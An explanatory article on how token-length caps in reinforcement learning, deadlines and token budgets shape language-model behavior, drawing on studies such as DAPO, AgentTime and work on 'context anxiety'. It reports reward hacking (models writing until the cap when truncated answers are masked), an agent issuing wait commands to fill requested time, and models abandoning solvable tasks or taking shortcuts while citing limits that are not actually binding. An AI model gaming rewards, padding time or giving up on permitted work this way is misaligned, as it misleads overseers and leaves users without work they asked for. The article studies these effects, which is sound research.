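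A length cap reflects real limits, since every token takes computing time and money, users have to wait for the answer, and a model can only handle a limited amount of text at once (its context window). But a training cap is often far below what the finished model may use, and then it is mostly a convenience. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, notes that a few very long answers can take up most of the generation time when a whole batch has to finish before the next update. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared training with a 16K-token cap throughout to starting at 8K and switching to 16K later. Both reached the same accuracy, and starting at 8K saved about 100 hours of training over 1,000 updates.

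### When the cap cuts off a sound answer

In training on mathematics problems, a program typically compares the model's final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. If the length cap cuts the model off before it states a final answer, the reward is 0, even if the reasoning was sound and nearly complete.

Partial-episode bootstrapping would replace the missing reward with an estimate of the unfinished answer's value. With a single reward at the end and no discounting, that value is the probability that the answer would have turned out right. If that probability is 0.7, the target at the cap should be 0.7.

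PPO has a value network that could supply this estimate, but many researchers now use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has none. GRPO has the model write several answers to the same question and compares their rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in answer *i* gets the same advantage *A<sub>i</sub>*. The formula requires a final reward for each answer and does not estimate what an unfinished answer is worth, so GRPO cannot bootstrap past the cap. Yang and colleagues find that methods without a value function dominate the training of language models, while bootstrapping remains largely unexplored. Researchers could instead let the model finish each answer, but the cap is there to avoid the extra computation.

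That leaves two simple options. The training code can penalize a truncated answer as if it were wrong, or it can mask the answer, which means leaving it out of the loss. He et al. tested two versions of masking, one that still counts the truncated answers' zero rewards in the group's mean and standard deviation and one that excludes them. The table shows the advantages for an invented group of eight answers, of which three are right, two wrong and three truncated.

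| Treatment of truncated answers | Right | Wrong | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalized | 1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Masked, but counted in the group's statistics | 1.29 | −0.77 | 0 |
| Masked and left out of the group's statistics | 0.82 | −1.22 | 0 |

With the penalty, the model learns to avoid hitting the cap as strongly as it learns to avoid mistakes. With either kind of masking, hitting the cap is better for the model than answering wrongly, and the difference is largest in the last row. A model that is unsure of its answer can therefore gain by writing until the cap cuts it off.

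This seems to be what happened when He and colleagues left truncated answers out of the statistics as well as the loss. The finished answers became more accurate, but the share of truncated answers kept rising and overall accuracy fell. They describe this as a form of reward hacking, in which the model raises its reward in a way the designers didn't intend.

### DAPO's graded penalty

*DAPO* proposes a penalty that begins before the cap. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and an answer of |*y*| tokens also receives

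$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} \\[4pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}) - |y|}{L_{\text{cache}}} & L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} < |y| \le L_{\max} \\[8pt] -1 & |y| > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

In the experiments, *L*<sub>max</sub> is 20,480 tokens and *L*<sub>cache</sub>, the length of the penalty zone, is 4,096. Answers of up to 16,384 tokens therefore incur no penalty. For an answer of 18,432 tokens, the penalty is

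$$\frac{16{,}384 - 18{,}432}{4{,}096} = -0.5$$

so it scores 0.5 if it is right and −1.5 if it is wrong. A truncated answer has no final answer, so it counts as wrong and scores −2.

With the penalty, the reward still drops by 2 at the cap, just as it does without it. A correct answer that barely fits scores 0, and a slightly longer one scores −2. But the reward now also falls as the answer approaches the cap. Unlike masking or a simple penalty for truncation, this method discourages long answers even when they are finished and correct.

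DAPO measured the effect on AIME 2024, a set of problems from a US high-school mathematics competition. Plain GRPO scored 30%, and masking truncated answers raised this to 36%. Another change brought the score to 38%, and the graded penalty then raised it to 41%. The changes were cumulative, so the size of each gain may depend on the order in which they were added.

### Conflicting results on masking

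When He and colleagues began training a 7-billion-parameter model with an 8K cap, the cap truncated about 40% of its answers. They penalized those answers, and the model's accuracy on the training problems rose. To explain the rise, they write accuracy as a product:

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{share of answers finished} \times \text{accuracy of finished answers}$$

For about the first 100 updates, nearly all the improvement came from finishing more answers, while the accuracy of the finished answers dropped sharply. The model seems to have learned to write shorter answers at the expense of accuracy, though the drop may partly reflect which problems it was finishing. Harder problems tend to need longer answers, so they would be the ones newly fitting under the cap.

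The shorter answers did not cause a lasting loss of accuracy. After the 8K stage, the model was about as accurate as the one it started from when tested with a 32K-token limit, but its average answer had shrunk from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400. When He and colleagues later raised the cap, both length and accuracy increased again. Masking during the 8K stage kept answers longer but didn't improve accuracy at 32K, so they left it out of their final recipe.

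*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested masking at four successive caps with a different 7-billion-parameter model. Masking clearly helped at 8K tokens, where about 30% of answers initially exceeded the cap. It helped less at 16K and made almost no difference at 24K. In the final stage, at 32K, the model did better without it. The table gives accuracy after that stage, in tests that allowed answers of up to 32K or 64K tokens. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

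| Test | Masked, 32K | Penalized, 32K | Masked, 64K | Penalized, 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 48.7 |

The mathematics gains are small. Random variation gives each AIME 2024 score a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. The advantage on both mathematics tests shrinks when the model has 64K tokens, so part of the benefit probably came from fitting more answers into 32K. The gain on the newer programming problems is larger, at about 3 points, and doesn't depend on the limit. The penalty followed three stages of training with masking, so the result supports switching from masking to a penalty, not penalizing from the start.

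Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I*, trained 8-billion-parameter models and found that masking helped considerably with an 8K cap but little with a 20K cap. The truncated answers help to explain the difference. More of them were repetitive text with no sign of ending under the 20K cap, whereas more were reasoning that needed more tokens under the 8K cap.

Giving a truncated answer zero reward is a mistake if the answer would have turned out right, but about correct if it would have gone in circles forever. As the cap gets longer, a larger share of the truncated answers are ones that would never have finished, so treating them as failures does less harm.

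The length of the cap doesn't fully explain the results. He and colleagues found no lasting benefit from masking even with an 8K cap that truncated 40% of answers. Their starting model and training problems differed from those of Liu, Yang and colleagues, and neither group tested the other's setup. Liu, Liu and colleagues also found that masking reduced the share of overlong answers that repeated themselves without ending, although one would expect a penalty to discourage such loops more. They suggest that penalizing unfinished answers interferes with learning when to produce the end token, since the model is penalized for text that had not reached a proper stopping point.

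A short cap can also improve later training. Liu, Yang and colleagues found that the 8K stage shortened the average answer from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000 and initially lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 48.4% to 44.6%. But the model then reached 56.7% in the 16K stage, compared with 51.8% for a model that had skipped the 8K stage. They think the short cap forces the model to compress its reasoning, which leaves room for harder problems once the cap rises.

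### A negotiation against the clock

After training, a language model may face deadlines that are part of the task. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of a model negotiate a job offer, one as the hiring manager and the other as the candidate. They had to agree on matters such as salary, signing bonus and vacation within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Each message used up time as if spoken at 150 words per minute, so a 90-word message took 36 seconds.

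In one condition, the models received only the total time, at the start. In the other, every message also included the time remaining, such as "137 seconds left". With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model that powered ChatGPT at the time, 12 of 300 negotiations (4%) ended in a deal in the first condition and 97 of 300 (32%) in the second. The first offers were worth about the same in both conditions, and the negotiations contained about the same number of words. The main difference was that the odds of accepting a comparable offer were more than six times as high when the models received the time remaining.

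The models could reach agreements under pressure. When Sehgal and colleagues replaced the deadline with a limit of five to nine messages, at least 98% of negotiations ended in a deal at every limit. The timed negotiations without updates averaged 6.7 messages, so most were long enough for an agreement. Without the artificial speaking speed, and with a deadline of 30 seconds, updates on the remaining time still raised the share of deals from 1% to 84%.

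A repeated warning that the deadline was approaching, with no number in it, produced even more deals than the countdown. The models therefore didn't need to know the exact time left to close a deal. Losing track of time doesn't fully explain why they made fewer deals without a countdown, because part of the problem was that they had trouble acting on a deadline by settling. Repeating the total time in every message had less effect, raising GPT-5.1's share of deals from 2.3% to 6.7%, compared with 23.0% for the countdown.

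Sehgal and colleagues also told models to estimate the elapsed and remaining time themselves before each message. The table gives the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Model | Total time once | Actual time left | Own estimate of time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7 | 23.7 | 35.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3 | 70.3 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.3 | 35.3 | 14.3 |

GPT-5.1 did better when it estimated the time itself than when it saw the actual time, but estimating didn't help GPT-5-mini at all. In the main experiment, the countdown produced a statistically significant improvement in five of the ten model configurations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed almost no deals with or without the countdown, so its results are weak evidence of how it uses time.

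This is weaker evidence for time-awareness than it appears from the 4% and 32% figures. Pardo and colleagues' agents had the clock during training and learned what to do at each point in the episode. The language models received time information only after training, and whether they used it well depended on the model and the wording of the message.

### How agents judge their own runtime

On tasks that take minutes or hours, an agent also has to judge how long its work will take. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this on 222 tasks, from exam questions to software projects and automated research. They asked three recent models to predict their runtimes, then timed them on the same tasks without a deadline. In separate runs, they told the models to work for a specific period, usually testing three lengths per task that rose in steps of four. Each model ran inside a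 harness, the software that gives it tools and carries out its commands. Fable 5.1 used Claude Code and the other two used Codex, and all three could check a clock.

| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Median actual runtime | 13 min | 6 min | 10 min |
| Typical error of a forecast | 2.6 times | 3.8 times | 2.9 times |
| Runs within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
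| Increase in runtime when the request was 16 times longer | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |

Most of the forecasts were too high, whereas people tend to underestimate how long their own work will take. Forecasting and keeping to a schedule were also separate skills. Astra followed requested durations closely, typically missing by a factor of 1.18, but its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.9. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, whatever the request. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped the harnesses on a subset of tasks, most of the difference between Fable and Astra remained, so the difference came mainly from the models.

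The models were much better at estimating how long a finished job had taken, as long as the record of their work still contained time stamps and other clues. Removing those clues raised Sol's typical error from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38, and Fable's and Astra's to about 2.6. Much of the increase for Sol and Astra came from short exam questions. The test covered only 23 tasks, but it suggests that the models mostly relied on those clues instead of estimating the time from the amount of work.

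A model can also keep to the requested time without using all of it for work. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs whose records the researchers could classify, the model issued a command to wait after it seemed to have finished. On almost two thirds of the tasks, each model got the same score with the longest requested time as with the shortest. If the reward depended only on duration, an agent would get as much reward for waiting as for working, so what it did with the time needs a separate check.

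### Giving up for fear of running out of tokens

A model that overestimates how much a job will take may not attempt it. The term "context anxiety" comes from Cognition, which rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. According to Kellogg (2025), in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, Cognition reported that the model was aware of the length of its context and summarized aggressively as it neared the end. According to fischerafael, in *The model that learned to worry*, Cognition saw it take shortcuts and wrap up tasks early. It consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its wrong estimates were oddly precise. To address this, Cognition enabled a version with a context window of one million tokens but capped its use at 200,000, which gave the model the impression of having plenty of room without raising the usable limit.

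*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, ICML 2026) systematically studies context anxiety, which it defines as a model's worry about token limits when it has enough tokens to solve the problem. The term describes what the model writes, such as "exceeds my capacity", and doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

The researchers used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so adding disks makes the task longer without changing its rules. The 270 puzzles needed between 7 and 4,095 moves. Other language models checked whether each attempt cited a lack of resources as the reason for failing. The table gives the share of each model's failures that the researchers attributed to context anxiety.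 In the rest, the model tried to solve the puzzle and got it wrong.

| Model | Failures due to context anxiety |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

Sonnet 4.5, the model that prompted the term, was among the least affected. All six models are much older than those of late 2026, so the percentages don't describe current models.

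Igbinedion and colleagues state that every puzzle fit well within the models' limits, which they say were typically 60,000 to 128,000 tokens. The margin may have been thin for the longest puzzles, so some of the worry about them may have been reasonable. If writing out a move takes ten tokens, 4,095 moves take about 41,000, which leaves a model with a 60,000-token limit only 19,000 for its reasoning.

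### Wrong estimates and their effects

Igbinedion and colleagues think that models give up because they overestimate how many tokens a solution needs. After each attempt, they asked the model to estimate how many tokens the answer had required and divided this by the number it had used. The estimates were about 24% too high when the model had expressed context anxiety and about 19% too low otherwise.

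Errors of this size could change whether a model gives up. Suppose it has 60,000 tokens left and a solution needs 50,000. If it overestimates by 24%, it expects to need 62,000 and gives up, whereas if it underestimates by 19%, it expects to need 40,500 and carries on. But the model gave its estimates after it had answered, so they don't show that the overestimate came before the decision. A model that has just declared a puzzle too long might well give a high estimate to match.

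The researchers also compared attempts with and without context anxiety, adjusting for the model and the number of disks. Accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower in attempts with context anxiety. Among correct answers, those that expressed it were 54% longer, or about 2,300 tokens. Both comparisons show only an association. The difference in length is hard to attribute to the anxiety because a longer answer gives a model more opportunities to mention its limits.

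Their fine-tuning experiment is better evidence. They collected correct solutions whose reasoning showed no sign of context anxiety and trained another model, GPT-OSS-20B, to imitate the reasoning. For comparison, they trained a second copy on unfiltered correct solutions. The training puzzles all had an even number of disks, and the test puzzles had an odd number. The last two rows test a different task, finding the shortest path across a grid.

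| Test | Original accuracy | Trained on filtered solutions | Trained on all correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 3 disks | 96.7% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Hanoi, 5 disks | 76.7% | 83.3% | 46.7% |
| Hanoi, 7 disks | 3.3% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest path, 5×5 grid | 3.3% | 30.0% | 23.3% |
| Shortest path, 7×7 grid | 0.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |

With filtering, the rate of context anxiety fell from 0.28 to 0.12 on five disks and from 0.63 to 0.34 on seven. So training can reduce the behavior, and the choice of examples matters. Accuracy improved much less. If each Hanoi score covers 30 puzzles, as in the main experiment, the model solved two more puzzles at five disks and one more at seven. At seven disks it gave up far less often but still failed almost every time, so most of those puzzles were probably beyond its ability. The gain on the 5×5 grid was larger, but training on all the correct solutions,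 without filtering, produced most of it too.

Another possible remedy is a token-budget message, a line in the model's input that states how many tokens are left. Like the countdown in the negotiations, it is a form of time-awareness. It could correct the mistake Cognition observed, where the model misjudged what it had left, but it would not correct the one Igbinedion and colleagues measured, where the model misjudged what the task required. A model needs roughly accurate estimates of both to decide whether to continue.

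### Whether training caps cause context anxiety

None of these studies shows that length caps in training cause models to give up early. Igbinedion and colleagues didn't vary the caps, and the success of their fine-tuning doesn't show where the behavior came from. Sehgal and colleagues suggest several reasons for poor use of deadlines, including a lack of information about time in the training text, but didn't test them. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko say their experiments can't determine where control over runtime comes from, but they hypothesize that models acquire it from reinforcement learning tasks that emphasize instructions about duration.

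The training studies show that caps change how much a model writes. In one case, the average answer fell from 12,500 tokens to 5,400, but the model was still solving the problems. Whether a cap encourages a model to give up, rather than just write less, depends on the scoring.

If right answers earn 1 and all others earn 0, a model has nothing to gain by giving up. Even a small chance of finishing is better than none. Under DAPO's rule, a short answer that gives up scores −1 and a truncated one scores −2. Suppose an attempt either finishes correctly before the penalty zone, with probability *q*, or runs into the cap. It is worth more than giving up if

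$$q - 2(1-q) > -1, \qquad \text{or} \quad q > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

On problems where its chance of finishing is below one third, the model would therefore learn to give up. If it still gave up on them after the cap rose, it would be responding to the training cap as if it were part of the task. This is only a calculation, and *DAPO* doesn't report that its model behaved this way. A direct test would train copies of one model with different caps and scoring rules, give them all the same large token budget, and count how often each gives up on puzzles that the others can solve.
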